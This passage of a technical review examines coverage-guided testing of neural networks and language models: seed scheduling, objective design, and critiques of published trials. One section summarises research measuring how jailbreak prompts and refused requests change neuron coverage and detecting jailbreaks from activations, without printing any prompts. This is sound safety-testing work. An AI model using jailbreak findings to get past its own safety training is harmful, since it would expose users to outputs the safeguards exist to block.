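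Practical shortcuts also change what enters the queue. Networks process many inputs at once, so DeepHunter (Xie et al.) measures the coverage of a whole batch of images and stores the batch if it adds any new coverage. One novel image can therefore bring in others that add none. TensorFuzz stores an input twice if a second run gives different coverage. With a language model that picks words partly at random, such a rule could fill the queue with copies of one prompt.

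### Four ways to combine score and coverage

The queue algorithm uses coverage as a gate, which a passing input either gets through or doesn't. A weighted sum adds the two readings instead:

value = w₁ × damage + w₂ × coverage gain

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* gives a general form for combining any number of measures, and RNN-Test's joint objective is one example. The tester has to put the measures on a common scale before combining them. If damage runs from 0 to 1 and coverage gain is a count of neurons, a gain of 50 will outweigh any damage score.

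A Pareto set can be built without assigning weights to the objectives. One input dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and the set contains every input that no other input dominates. GATAS uses this approach to trade lost words against sound quality, and STELLAR-D uses it to trade bad scores against distance from known failures. STELLAR-D uses the standard NSGA-II algorithm, which prefers dominant inputs and, among those that rank equally, the ones with few close neighbours.

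The fourth design is the archive with one place per cell, as in MAP-Elites, where an input competes only with others of its kind.

| Design | What it rewards | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gate | Reaching any new unit without failing | It ignores how close an input is to failing, and stores nothing once coverage saturates |
| Weighted sum | A high total | The weights can decide the result, and a high value on one measure hides a zero on the other |
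| Pareto set | Being unbeaten across all objectives | It keeps inputs that are extreme on one objective and useless on the rest, and with many objectives it keeps nearly everything |
| Archive | Doing the most damage within a cell | It can't separate failures that share a cell, and it gives places to harmless inputs |

### Five candidates under each design

The target model labels the earlier restaurant review, "The waiter was kind and the soup was hot", positive with 98% confidence. Five mutations of it give the following made-up results. Damage is the drop in the probability of "positive", so a candidate fails if its damage exceeds 0.48. Coverage gain is the number of new neurons a candidate reaches, and no two candidates reach the same new ones.

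| | Change | Kind of edit | Valid | Damage | Coverage gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "kind" becomes "knid" | Typing error | Yes | 0.60 | 4 |
| B | "kind" becomes "pleasant" | Replacement | Yes | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | "waiter" becomes "young waiter" | Insertion | Yes | 0.05 | 6 |
| D | "soup" becomes "soop" | Typing error | Yes | 0.20 | 5 |
| E | "hot" becomes "cold" | Replacement | No | 0.70 | 9 |

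The validity check removes E, and every design reports A as a failure. They differ in what they keep for further mutation.

| Design | Kept |
|---|---|
| Coverage gate that drops failures | C, D |
| Coverage gate that keeps failures | A, C, D |
| Weighted sum, equal weights, best two | A, D |
| Weighted sum, 0.9 for damage and 0.1 for coverage, best two | A, B |
| Pareto set | A, C, D |
| Archive with a cell for each kind of edit | A, B, C |

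Dividing the coverage gain by 10 puts it on the same scale as damage for the weighted sums. With equal weights, A scores 0.50, D 0.35, C 0.325 and B 0.15. Giving damage more weight moves B into second place, with 0.27 to D's 0.23. The Pareto set leaves out B because A has both a higher coverage gain and more damage. It keeps C, which hardly affects the model, because C has the largest coverage gain of the valid candidates. The archive keeps B as the only valid replacement and drops D because A does more damage with the same kind of edit.

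Without the validity check, E would have the highest weighted sum and replace B in the archive. It would also be the only member of the Pareto set, because it beats all four valid candidates on both measures. The search would then mutate a sentence whose expected label may be wrong.

### Choosing the next seed

After deciding what to store, the program needs a schedule for mutating it. Taking the oldest input first gives every seed a turn but delays the follow-up of new discoveries. Random choice has no such bias, and Odena and Goodfellow found that it worked acceptably. They settled on a rule that favours new arrivals because it was faster:

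chance of picking input k = e^(tₖ − t) / Σⱼ e^(tⱼ − t)

Here t is the current time and tₖ is when input k entered the store. If one input arrives at each time step, the newest is picked about 63% of the time. The idea is that a recently stored input is more likely to lead to new coverage.

DeepHunter favours seeds that it has seldom mutated. As Vekariya and colleagues write the rule, a seed s that the program has mutated g(s) times has the selection probability

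P(s) = 1 − g(s)/γ if g(s) < (1 − p_min) × γ, and p_min otherwise

With γ = 20 and p_min = 0.1, for example, the probability starts at 1, falls to 0.5 after ten mutations, and stays at 0.1 from the eighteenth onwards. The minimum means that old seeds can still be chosen.

The survey describes another scheduler, DeepController, which combines a seed's past coverage gains, the number of times the program has picked it, and its age. DLRegion starts with inputs on which the model is least confident. A scheduler can also favour seeds that reach rarely covered units, because their mutations start from less explored behaviour. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adds a second selection formula for the later stages of a search, when coverage gains become small.

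Favouring seeds that have already produced failures can keep a search stuck on one weakness, because a seed that repeatedly exposes it keeps receiving more of the search budget. Favouring seeds on which the model has low confidence also inflates the failure count. If the model labels a review positive with only 52% confidence, almost any edit may cause a failure, which reveals little about the edit.

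Vekariya and colleagues compared three schedules on image classifiers by measuring the share of initial seeds that led to at least one failure. The share was 7% on average for a version of TensorFuzz's rule, which picks from the five newest inputs and one random one. It was 65% for DeepHunter's rule and 78% for Equalized Sampling, the rule Vekariya and colleagues proposed, which goes through the queue and skips any input whose original seed has already had more than 100 mutations.

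The low figure for the newest-first rule shows how narrow a search can become. Retraining on the failures this rule found also lowered a 100-class image classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 43 percentage points, whereas retraining on the failures from Equalized Sampling raised it by 3 points.

The advantage of Equalized Sampling over DeepHunter is less certain. The two were nearly level on photographs of house numbers, at 49% and 48%. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many of those seeds failed to trigger new coverage, but there were also 24,166 seeds and only 15,000 rounds. If each round picks one seed, no schedule could have used more than 62% of them. Changing the limit from 100 to other values between 50 and 250 changed the result by only about one percentage point. Seeds were picked about twice each or less on average, so such a limit can restrict only a few frequently picked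 seeds, and taking inputs in queue order may explain most of the advantage.

### Choosing the initial seeds

Most coverage-guided searches start from a random sample of existing inputs, but the survey describes several alternatives. Some tools sample from every class so that the starting set includes rare labels. DFuzzer, which doesn't use coverage, adds seeds one at a time and chooses each to be far from those it already has. Testers of ordinary software often look for the smallest set of seeds that keeps the coverage of the whole collection, to avoid spending time on redundant ones.

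According to the survey, Zhi and colleagues chose seeds for their coverage, for signs that the model might get them wrong, for their value in making the model more robust, and for combinations of these goals. Selecting for coverage or likely errors made the later search more effective. Selecting for several goals at once gave promising results for making the model more robust.

Starting from questions on a narrow range of topics can also limit a search for language-model tests. In the LeCov experiments, Xie and colleagues generated the same number of tests from questions in one category as from questions in all categories, and got less coverage from the single category. Swapping words in a question about history is unlikely to produce one about medicine.

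Vekariya and colleagues started with every test image that the model classified correctly, which avoided having to choose a sample. With a large language model, the budget may run out before every seed has been used.

### Searching for the best combination of edits

A search can also choose which mutations to apply. Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, looked for groups of metamorphic relations that cause many failures while using few resources. They did not measure coverage, but they compared a weighted sum with three multi-objective algorithms on the same problem.

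The study started with 240 relations built from 42 kinds of edit, such as deleting characters or replacing words with synonyms. A combined relation applies up to four edits to the same text. Each group contains between 3 and 30 relations, single or combined. The search creates new groups by swapping relations between two existing groups, by adding, deleting or replacing relations, and by joining or splitting combined relations.

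The first objective is the success rate, with an adjustment for edits that distort the text:

adjusted success = success rate × similarity between the original and edited texts

The similarity is the cosine between two embeddings. For example, an edit that changes the model's answer on 33% of texts and has a similarity of 0.87 has an adjusted success of 0.29. A destructive edit that changes 68% of the answers but has a similarity of 0.11 gets only 0.07. A group's adjusted success is the average over its relations and test texts.

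The second objective is the total number of tokens that the target model reads and writes when the tester runs the group, since commercial services charge by the token. The weighted-sum version minimises

0.5 × (1 − adjusted success) + 0.5 × normalised token count

The multi-objective algorithms treat the two terms as separate objectives. NSGA-II and SPEA2 both rank groups by dominance and favour those in less crowded regions. MOEA/D splits the problem into many smaller ones, each balancing the objectives differently, and solves them together. The baseline was a random search that generated new groups without reusing parts of earlier ones.

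Hyun and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, each on sentiment analysis and summarisation. The programs kept 100 groups at a time for 1,200 rounds (the paper also lists 2,000 in its settings). Each evaluation used 50 texts drawn at random from 600 reviews and news items. The researchers repeated every search 30 times.

All four algorithms beat random search on both tasks and both models. MOEA/D reached the best fitness values. The weighted sum came second and nearly matched it on sentiment analysis with Gemini. But on summarisation, NSGA-II scored nearly twice as high as MOEA/D on hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible trade-offs a set of solutions dominates. MOEA/D had found a few very good groups but little variety. It also took about 13 to 19 hours per sentiment search, compared with 4 to 6 for the others, and nearly ten times as long as the others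 on summarisation. The weighted sum therefore looks like the better choice for most testers.

The comparison with random search is less impressive than it sounds, because Hyun and colleagues judged the random search on both adjusted success and token use, although it optimized only adjusted success. In the published procedure, the random search replaces its best group whenever a new one has a higher adjusted success, however many tokens the new group uses.

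The two objectives also favor small groups, because adjusted success is an average while token cost is a sum. Removing the least successful relation from a group can't lower the average, and it always saves tokens. On a fixed set of texts, the best groups therefore all have three relations, the minimum size. Neither objective rewards relations for finding different failures, so a tester who needs variety would have to add a third objective.

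The results fit this pattern. Hyun and colleagues report pressure towards small groups, and the same three kinds of edit recurred in the best groups from every search: writing letters as similar-looking digits ("m33t" for "meet"), adding random words, and replacing words with synonyms. Combinations made up only about a third of the relations that the four algorithms selected, even though 240 single relations can form 28,680 pairs. The similarity factor probably contributed to that low share, since each extra edit tends to lower it.

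A tester could start with these three edits. Each repetition of a search used about 3.5 million tokens, so repeating it is worthwhile only if the tester will use the resulting group many times.

### When the search exploits the score

A search raises whatever score the tester chooses, including in ways the tester didn't intend. It can raise word error rate by covering the speech with noise, or raise input perplexity by generating gibberish.

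Multiplying the success rate by similarity makes this harder, but a search can still favor less valid edits because they succeed more often. An edit with a success rate of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.36, which beats the milder edit's 0.29, although it may have changed the right answer in many of the texts. A minimum similarity would exclude the worst cases whatever their success rate, but embedding filters would still miss some changes in meaning, such as a word swapped for its opposite.

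It also helps to use a different check for the final report than for the search. In their safety tests, Sorokin and colleagues guide the search with a judge's graded score, then ask for a yes-or-no verdict. This can catch an answer that scored badly by chance. But GPT-4o-mini makes both judgments, so its consistent errors can pass both checks.

### Order effects and empty queues

When a search keeps only inputs that add coverage, the order in which it tests them can change which ones it keeps. Suppose input A activates neuron 1, and input B activates neurons 1 and 2. If the search tests A first, it keeps both. If it tests B first, it discards A, because A adds no new coverage. Total coverage is the same either way, but in the second case the search has one fewer input it could mutate.

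Kim and colleagues found on image classifiers that input order also changes the total reported for NLC, which measures how widely a layer's activations spread. Ren and colleagues warn that input order adds some randomness to NLC on transformers as well. Repeating a search with different random orders shows how much the result depends on the order.

Saturation can stop a search altogether when seeds leave the queue after one use, as in LeCov's procedure. If each mutation puts r new inputs into the queue on average, and r stays below 1, then N initial seeds last for about

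N / (1 − r) rounds

A queue of 100 seeds lasts about 1,000 rounds if 90% of mutations add coverage, but only about 111 rounds if 10% do. As coverage fills up, a smaller share of mutations add to it, so the queue empties faster. Returning each seed to the queue keeps the queue from running out, but the program then keeps making small changes to the same inputs.

For criteria that measure how unusual an input is compared with the training data, Vekariya and colleagues instead count a gain whenever a candidate is more unusual than its parent. This lets the search continue after overall coverage stops rising. But a candidate qualifies even if many earlier ones were just as unusual, and each generation can move further from ordinary inputs.

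### Drift in meaning

If each edit has a 95% chance of leaving the right answer unchanged, independently of the others, ten edits leave it unchanged only about 60% of the time. A search that keeps mutating its own results will therefore produce a larger share of invalid tests as it goes on, even if each edit looks safe.

Comparing each candidate only with its immediate parent can still let inputs drift far from the original. A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees between two embeddings. Three edits that each pass a threshold of 0.9 can therefore turn the embedding by up to about 78 degrees, reducing its similarity to the original to 0.22.

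DeepHunter measures most changes against the original image instead. It allows at most one rotation, shift or similar geometric change, because several together could make the picture meaningless. After such a change, it compares later versions with the original image changed in the same way, since the pixels would otherwise not line up. TensorFuzz has an optional limit on the total difference from the original image, but no such limit for text mutations.

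For text, a program can store the original sentence with each mutated version and run the validity check on the two together. This check also limits how many edits can build up. If it rejects most inputs after two or three edits, a guided search loses much of its advantage over one that mutates only the original seeds.

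## Whether coverage guidance finds more failures

Researchers have tested coverage guidance in two ways. Some check whether test sets with higher coverage contain more failures. Others run one search with guidance and one without, and compare how many failures each finds. The second method is more informative for testers, but it is easy to bias towards the guided search.

### The dispute over image models

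Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage because it distinguishes test sets that have the same code coverage. A full set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated 57.7% of the neurons in one of their classifiers, and 76.4% and 83.6% in two others. They also found that DeepXplore's failing images differed more from their seeds when the program searched for images that activated new neurons as well as causing failures. These results are about variety and don't show that a test set with higher coverage contains more failures.

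In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the link between coverage and failures on six image classifiers and two driving models. They took two standard attacks, which change an image slightly to make a model fail, and added a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly across a layer's neurons. Varying the weight of this term gave them 2,095 test sets with different levels of coverage. For each model, attack and coverage threshold, they correlated coverage with the share of images that fooled the model. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Strong positive correlations were also rare between coverage and how natural the images looked (1 of 64), and between coverage and how evenly the model's answers were spread over the possible labels (3 of 64).

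Harel-Canada and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude in their abstract that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects. Most of the correlations were weak, and at three of the four thresholds they averaged close to zero. The added coverage term also interferes with the attack, because both act on the same pixels. As the term's weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%, and many other added goals might have had a similar effect. The experiment does show that coverage is a poor predictor of failures. The researchers say that coverage may still have uses, and warn mainly against making it the objective of a search.

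Other critics reached similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that adversarial images occur throughout the regions that fine-grained criteria define. It argues that the failures credited to high coverage more likely came from searches designed to cause failures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) also compares coverage-guided generation with gradient-based attacks. Ren and colleagues say that study and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) are among those that exposed limits of the criteria, such as a weak correlation with model quality.

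Defenders responded with new criteria. Yuan and colleagues, who designed one called NLC, argued that a good criterion should rank adversarial images above ordinary ones. They argued that it should also rank 10,000 ordinary images above 1,000 images that had been perturbed in the same way as the adversarial ones but without changing the model's answer. Many older criteria passed the first test, but only NLC passed both. Yuan and colleagues took this as evidence that the older criteria respond to the perturbation rather than the failure.

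Kim and colleagues reject both rankings. They see no reason why failing images should have higher coverage, since in ordinary software one test that exposes a bug usually covers less code than a broad set of passing tests. They add that perturbed images lie close to the point where the model changes its answer, which makes them useful tests even when the model gets them right. They do accept the design of another experiment by Yuan's team, which compared how well the criteria guide mutation.

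### Separating errors from mere novelty

Ren and colleagues studied the same question in six transformers, ranging from ALBERT with 12 million parameters to Llama 2 with 7 billion. The others were BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. Four of the six tasks were classification: sorting news stories, judging sentiment, deciding whether two questions are equivalent, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarisation.

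The seven criteria were neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, causality-aware coverage and two versions of NLC, one of which ignores inputs that lower its value. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage each had three settings, making 11 measures in all.

The experiment began with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. Adding 5,000 adversarial versions raised nearly every coverage measure. On Llama 2, for example, boundary coverage rose from 45.0% to between 61.6% and 67.5%, depending on the attack used to produce the texts. Ma and colleagues had seen similar increases with images.

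As a control, Ren and colleagues then made another 5,000 texts with similar changes to letters and words, but kept only those that the model still classified correctly. If coverage responds to errors, the adversarial texts should raise it much more than these harmless ones. The table shows the increase in coverage in percentage points, with harmless texts first and adversarial texts second.

| Criterion | GPT-2 and Llama 2 | BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT | T5 |
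|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| K-multisection (100 sections) | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Averaged over all 11 measures and three groups of models, harmless texts raised coverage by 4.6 points and adversarial texts by 4.8. The difference is 0.23 points, though the paper's text gives 0.28% in one place and 0.32% in others. About 95% of the increase therefore came from adding unfamiliar text, whether or not the model got it wrong.

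The small difference is probably real for most criteria. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five subsamples, and the difference was usually statistically significant except for NLC. But the adversarial texts may contain more edits than the harmless ones, because an attack keeps editing until the answer changes. If so, the extra edits account for part of the difference.

The clearest exception is neuron coverage on GPT-2 and Llama 2, which adversarial texts increased twice as much as harmless ones did. Boundary coverage rose far more overall, but by almost the same amount for both kinds of text.

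A search that rewards new coverage will thus give a harmless typing error nearly the same reward as a serious failure. Guidance may still help, because a passing input can be a step towards a failing one, as "baof" was towards "bad!". Only a comparison of searches can show whether such steps exist in a language model.

### Paraphrases, refusals and jailbreaks

Zhou and colleagues looked for a link between coverage and safety failures in larger models. They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and added either 500 paraphrases of them, 500 plainly harmful requests of the kind that safety-trained models refuse, or 500 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful answers that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Coverage under a useful criterion should rise little with the paraphrases and a lot with the jailbreaks.

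The table gives the increase in coverage relative to the ordinary queries, averaged across four models (OPT-125M, Llama 2, Pythia-12B and Gemma 2). Zhou and colleagues measured coverage in the attention layers, at the last token of each query.

| Criterion | Paraphrases | Refused requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
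| Top-k patterns | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz's distance rule | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

Top-k patterns did not distinguish jailbreaks from paraphrases. Adding 500 queries to 1,500 can produce at most 33.3% more patterns, and almost every query counted as new, including the paraphrases. NLC separated the two best on average, but its increase for jailbreaks ranged from 5% on Llama 2 to 109% on OPT-125M. Zhou and colleagues preferred neuron coverage and top-k coverage, which gave more consistent results across models. When the new queries replaced 500 ordinary ones instead of being added to them, neuron coverage fell by 4.0% with paraphrases and rose by 10.7% with jailbreaks, so the size of the test set doesn't explain the difference.

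The results also depended on where Zhou and colleagues measured coverage. In the feed-forward networks between the attention layers, jailbreaks raised neuron coverage by only 3.0%. In the three larger models, the gap between jailbreaks and paraphrases shrank as the measurement moved from the end of the query to later tokens of the answer.

The figures for refused requests are harder to interpret. On OPT-125M and Llama 2, every ordinary query had its own pattern, but the 500 refused requests added only 370 patterns on each model. The most likely explanation is that about 130 of the requests were duplicates, which would lower their coverage on every criterion.

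A larger problem is that jailbreak prompts often wrap a request in a long and unusual template, and unusual text raises coverage by itself. Jailbreak prompts raised coverage even in OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, which have no safety training and therefore no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the templates may be responsible in these two models.

A control like Ren and colleagues' would put harmless requests into the same templates, or compare successful jailbreaks with ones the model refused. In the RACC experiments, harmless instructions raised coverage on neuron-level criteria more than harmful requests did, which suggests that much of the effect would remain with such a control.

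Zhou and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in each attention layer. Its average accuracy over six datasets was between 92% and 95%, depending on the model, so neuron activity does carry information about the kind of prompt. But the classifier learned which layers matter from thousands of labelled examples, whereas a coverage criterion counts every newly covered neuron equally.

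### Coverage as a measure of variety

Neuron coverage did better when Ren and colleagues used it to compare how varied test sets were. They adapted Yuan and colleagues' design to build three sets: 5,000 different texts, a set of the same size made by repeatedly perturbing a small sample of those texts, and a larger set made the same way. They expected coverage to be highest for the different texts and lowest for the small perturbed set. The tables show this order in 26 of 33 cases on classification and 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation, or 44 of 55 in all (the paper's text gives the total as 56). Most of the exceptions involved NLC or low thresholds for neuron coverage.

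Part of that order is easy to satisfy, because a larger set of perturbed texts will usually cover more than a smaller one from the same sample. In the more informative comparison, between the two sets of equal size, the different texts had higher coverage in 52 of the 55 cases and tied in the other three, where neuron coverage had nearly saturated.

Coverage also varied with the mix of categories. Doubling the number of texts from one category raised Llama 2's boundary coverage from 31.3% to only 32.7%, while adding the same number from another category raised it to 45.0%. The expected order held in 30 of 33 cases.

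Kim and colleagues' objection to the original design also applies here, since texts that look repetitive to a reader may be varied to the network. In these experiments, though, the criteria mostly matched how repetitive the texts look to a reader. If the criteria haven't saturated, a tester can reasonably use them to check whether a test set is repetitive, but this check doesn't show whether a varied set contains more failures.

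### Guided and unguided mutation of text

To test guidance directly, Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 randomly chosen texts and generated 10,000 mutants by replacing words with synonyms, changing the tense or repeating text. They compared a search that mutated texts at random with one that used the queue algorithm described earlier, guided by three of the criteria that need the least computation, separately and together. For translation and summarisation, they measured the fall in BLEU instead of counting failures.

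| Guidance | Failures in 10,000 mutants | Time, classification | Fall in BLEU | Time, translation and summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not given | 7.11% | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s | 7.56% | 2,146 s |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s | 7.94% | 2,990 s |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s | 7.61% | 3,842 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s | 10.65% | 7,702 s |

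With all three criteria, the success rate rose from 15.9% to 20.5%, a gain of 4.6 percentage points, or 29% more failures. (The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but the abstract matches the table.) Neuron coverage alone found 15 more failures than random mutation. This gain could easily be chance, because two runs of the same random search at this size would differ by 50 or more failures about a third of the time, even if every mutant were independent. Chance is less likely to explain the larger gains, but mutants of the same text tend to succeed or fail together, so the counts are less reliable than those from 10,000 independent tests.

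Ren and colleagues attribute the combination's advantage to criteria that capture complementary aspects of the model. But strong activation coverage can't complement boundary coverage, which already includes everything it counts. Any text that raises strong activation coverage would have joined the queue under boundary coverage alone, so the combination in effect adds only plain neuron coverage. Surprisingly, this produced 230 more failures than boundary coverage alone, when neuron coverage by itself had contributed 15. Repeated runs would show how much of the increase was due to chance.

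### Edits on top of edits

The two searches also differ in what they can mutate. Ren and colleagues describe the unguided search as applying random mutations to the initial dataset. The guided search can take a mutant that passed and edit it again, so some of its texts contain several edits.

Suppose a model correctly labels a review positive with 95% confidence, and each of two edits would lower that by 25 points. Either edit alone leaves 70%, so the review still passes, but both together leave 45%, and the model mislabels it. A search that makes only single edits to the original review will never find this failure, but one that also edits passing mutants can find it without measuring neuron activations.

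Both searches use the same mutations and produce the same number of mutants, so apart from luck, the guided search's advantage must come from editing its own mutants. The experiment doesn't show whether choosing those mutants by coverage worked better than choosing them at random. The published procedure suggests that the selection was loose, because it measures the coverage of all the mutants made from one seed together. A single novel mutant therefore appears to let the other passing ones into the queue as well.

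LeCov's trial compared coverage-guided search with a search that queued inputs at random. The guided search found more failures on trivia questions, but the trial included no check that the edited questions still had the same answers.

Stacked edits also raise the risk of invalid tests. Ren and colleagues left out word swaps because they can change the meaning ("I saw a man with a telescope" becomes "I saw a telescope with a man"). They describe no check on the mutants from the other edits, although synonyms and changes of tense can also alter the right answer. If, hypothetically, 10% of the unguided failures and 30% of the guided ones were false alarms, both searches would have found about 1,430 real failures. Some other tests of this kind have had false alarm rates of 40% or more.

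The BLEU results have a similar weakness. If a mutation changes a sentence from present to past tense, a correct translation will also be in the past tense, and its BLEU score will fall because the human translation is still in the present. Repeating part of a text can lower the score in the same way. Some of the drop in BLEU therefore comes from correct translations of altered sentences, and a search that stacks edits will produce more such cases.

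### Equal numbers of tests and equal time

Ren and colleagues' guided and unguided searches each produced 10,000 mutants, but measuring coverage takes time that the unguided search could have used to produce more. The paper doesn't report how long the unguided search took, and it isn't clear whether the times it does report are totals or only the extra time for guidance.

If the reported times are totals, the search guided by neuron coverage ran 10,000 mutants in 97 seconds, and an unguided search should be at least that fast. In the 265 seconds that the search guided by the combined criteria took, an unguided search could run about 27,000 mutants. At the same success rate, it would find about 4,300 failures, more than twice the 2,045 that the guided search found.

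If the times are extra, the unguided search has 265 more seconds to find 456 failures. It would need about 2,900 more mutants, or 11 a second. A modern graphics card can run a model of BERT's size on far more than 11 short texts a second, so the unguided search would probably find more failures on that model under this reading too. Running a 7-billion-parameter model that writes long answers takes up more of the total time, so the outcome is harder to predict.

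Ren and colleagues point out that larger batches, parallel computation and faster hardware could reduce the time needed to measure coverage. That would help guidance most when the model itself is slow, because the measurement would then add little to the time each test takes. A raw count of failures also favours searches that produce many inputs. An unguided search that produces 27 mutants of every text may report the same weakness many times, and the results for the guided and unguided searches do not show how many different seeds or kinds of error the failures came from.

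### Guidance on models that read code

CoCoFuzzing, a tool for testing models that process code, avoids two of these problems. It uses edits that provably leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as adding a branch that never runs, declaring an unused variable, or adding zero to a number. A model that summarises or names a piece of code should therefore give the same answer after any of these edits. *CoCoFuzzing* (by Wei, Huang and colleagues, a different Wei from the one behind RACC) defines ten of them for Java. The edits make the code less natural, so the tool applies at most three to each program, which keeps the added code below about 30% on average.

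For each seed, the guided search tries all ten edits, keeps the result that activates the most new neurons, and repeats this from the kept result, up to three times. The unguided search applies three random edits one after another and keeps all three results. The target models were NeuralCodeSum, a transformer that summarizes code in one sentence, and two older designs, CODE2SEQ and CODE2VEC, that predict the name of a piece of code. The table gives BLEU for the summaries and F1 for the names, both on a scale of 0 to 100, and lower scores mean more damaging tests.

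| Tests | NeuralCodeSum | CODE2SEQ | CODE2VEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original programs | 40.82 | 71.16 | 47.68 |
| Three random edits | 8.59 | 63.36 | 42.93 |
| Guided edits | 6.20 | 55.46 | 34.53 |
| Most damaging single edit | 6.02 | 58.65 | 41.04 |

The guided tests lowered the score more than the random tests did on all three models, and at least twice as much on CODE2SEQ and CODE2VEC. But at each step the guided search ran the model on ten candidates and kept one, while the random search ran it on only one. With the same number of runs, the random search could also have tried ten candidates at each step and kept the most damaging.

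The last row of the table shows how much the choice of edit matters. Inserting one unreachable "if" statement into every program lowered NeuralCodeSum's score slightly more than the guided search did. On each model, the most damaging single edit lowered the score more than three random edits did. Much of the guided search's advantage could therefore come from avoiding weak edits such as renaming a variable. A fairer comparison would be with a method that finds the most damaging edit on a few programs and then applies it three times to each of the others.

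There is some evidence that edits that activate more new neurons do more damage. On CODE2SEQ, the five edits that insert unreachable code each activated more than 50 new neurons on average and did the most damage, while the other five activated fewer than 40 and did less. However, an unreachable loop or branch also adds more text than a renamed variable or an extra zero, so counting added words might have ranked the edits about as well.

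The results for CODE2VEC need particular caution. When Wei and colleagues repeated six of the single edits ten times, the model's average scores were between 55 and 61, well above its score of 47.68 on unedited programs in the main experiment. They don't explain the discrepancy. The guided search took about ten hours for 1,000 programs, and they identify calculating neuron coverage as the bottleneck.

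### What a fair trial would compare

Four searches with the same seeds, mutations and validity check could separate the effect of coverage from the effects of stacked edits and extra computation, which comparison with a single unguided search can't do.

| Search | What it mutates |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | The original inputs |
| Random queue | The originals and a random selection of passing mutants |
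| Coverage queue | The originals and the passing mutants that add coverage |
| Score queue | The originals and the passing mutants that lowered the model's confidence most |

Comparing the seeds-only search with the random queue measures the benefit of stacking edits. Comparing the random queue with the coverage queue measures what coverage adds, provided that both store the same number of mutants and allow the same number of edits. The score queue tests whether a signal that takes less computation works as well, using the model's probabilities but not its neuron activations. The comparison matters because coverage guidance alone barely changed DeepSpeech's average error in RNN-Test's trial.

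Each search should get the same amount of time, including the time spent measuring coverage, checking validity and running any judge model. Also reporting the results after an equal number of model runs would show whether guidance might find more failures if its code were faster. Repeating each search with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

People should then check a random sample of failures from each search without knowing which search found them. Multiplying each search's failure count by the share of its sample that is valid corrects for any extra false alarms from guidance. The trial should also count the seeds that led to a failure and the kinds of failure found, because a search that finds fewer but more varied failures, as STELLAR-D did, can still be worth running.

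In a small trial on Llama 2, Zhou and colleagues compared choosing seeds by coverage gain with choosing them at random, and let both searches build on their own results. Choosing by coverage gain produced more failures, but the trial used only five starting prompts, which is too few to show whether the result would hold in other tests.

### The models behind the evidence

Most of these experiments used models that are now several generations old. Those in Ren and colleagues' study came out between 2018 and 2023, and the largest has 7 billion parameters. The largest model Zhou and colleagues tested was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, from 2024. The models tested with CoCoFuzzing are older and smaller still, and Wei and colleagues didn't test pre-trained code models such as CodeBERT.

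Ren and colleagues argue that model size matters little within the range they tested, because coverage reflected the variety of a test set about equally well on BERT, T5 and Llama 2. But they report the results of the guided search only as totals, which don't show whether guidance helped more on Llama 2 than on BERT. Today's leading models also differ from these in more than size. Many write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so each neuron has thousands of tokens on which to become active, and a criterion that counts activity on any token would saturate sooner.

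All the neuron-level criteria require access to the model's activations. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone can get it for a model with public weights. A customer who tests a commercial chatbot or speech recogniser through its public interface usually sees only the output, and sometimes a few token probabilities. That customer could run a guided search on an open model and then test the commercial one with the inputs that caused failures, but none of these trials measured how many such inputs would also cause failures in the second model.

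## Choosing which tests to run, label or train on

Once a guided search has finished creating inputs, or a company has collected a year of customers' requests, the tester has a fixed pool that is usually larger than anyone can check. A model may get through 100,000 requests overnight, but people still have to read the answers or transcribe the recordings, so the tester has to select. Mistakes are easier to correct in selection than in search, because the tester can come back to an input left in the pool, whereas a search never mutates an input it has discarded.

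Which tests to select depends on their purpose. A developer looking for faults wants the tests most likely to fail ranked first, so that checking can stop at any point. A tester estimating a model's accuracy from a few labels needs a sample that resembles the whole pool. A team that reruns its tests after every model change wants to drop tests that duplicate others.

### Ranking by uncertainty

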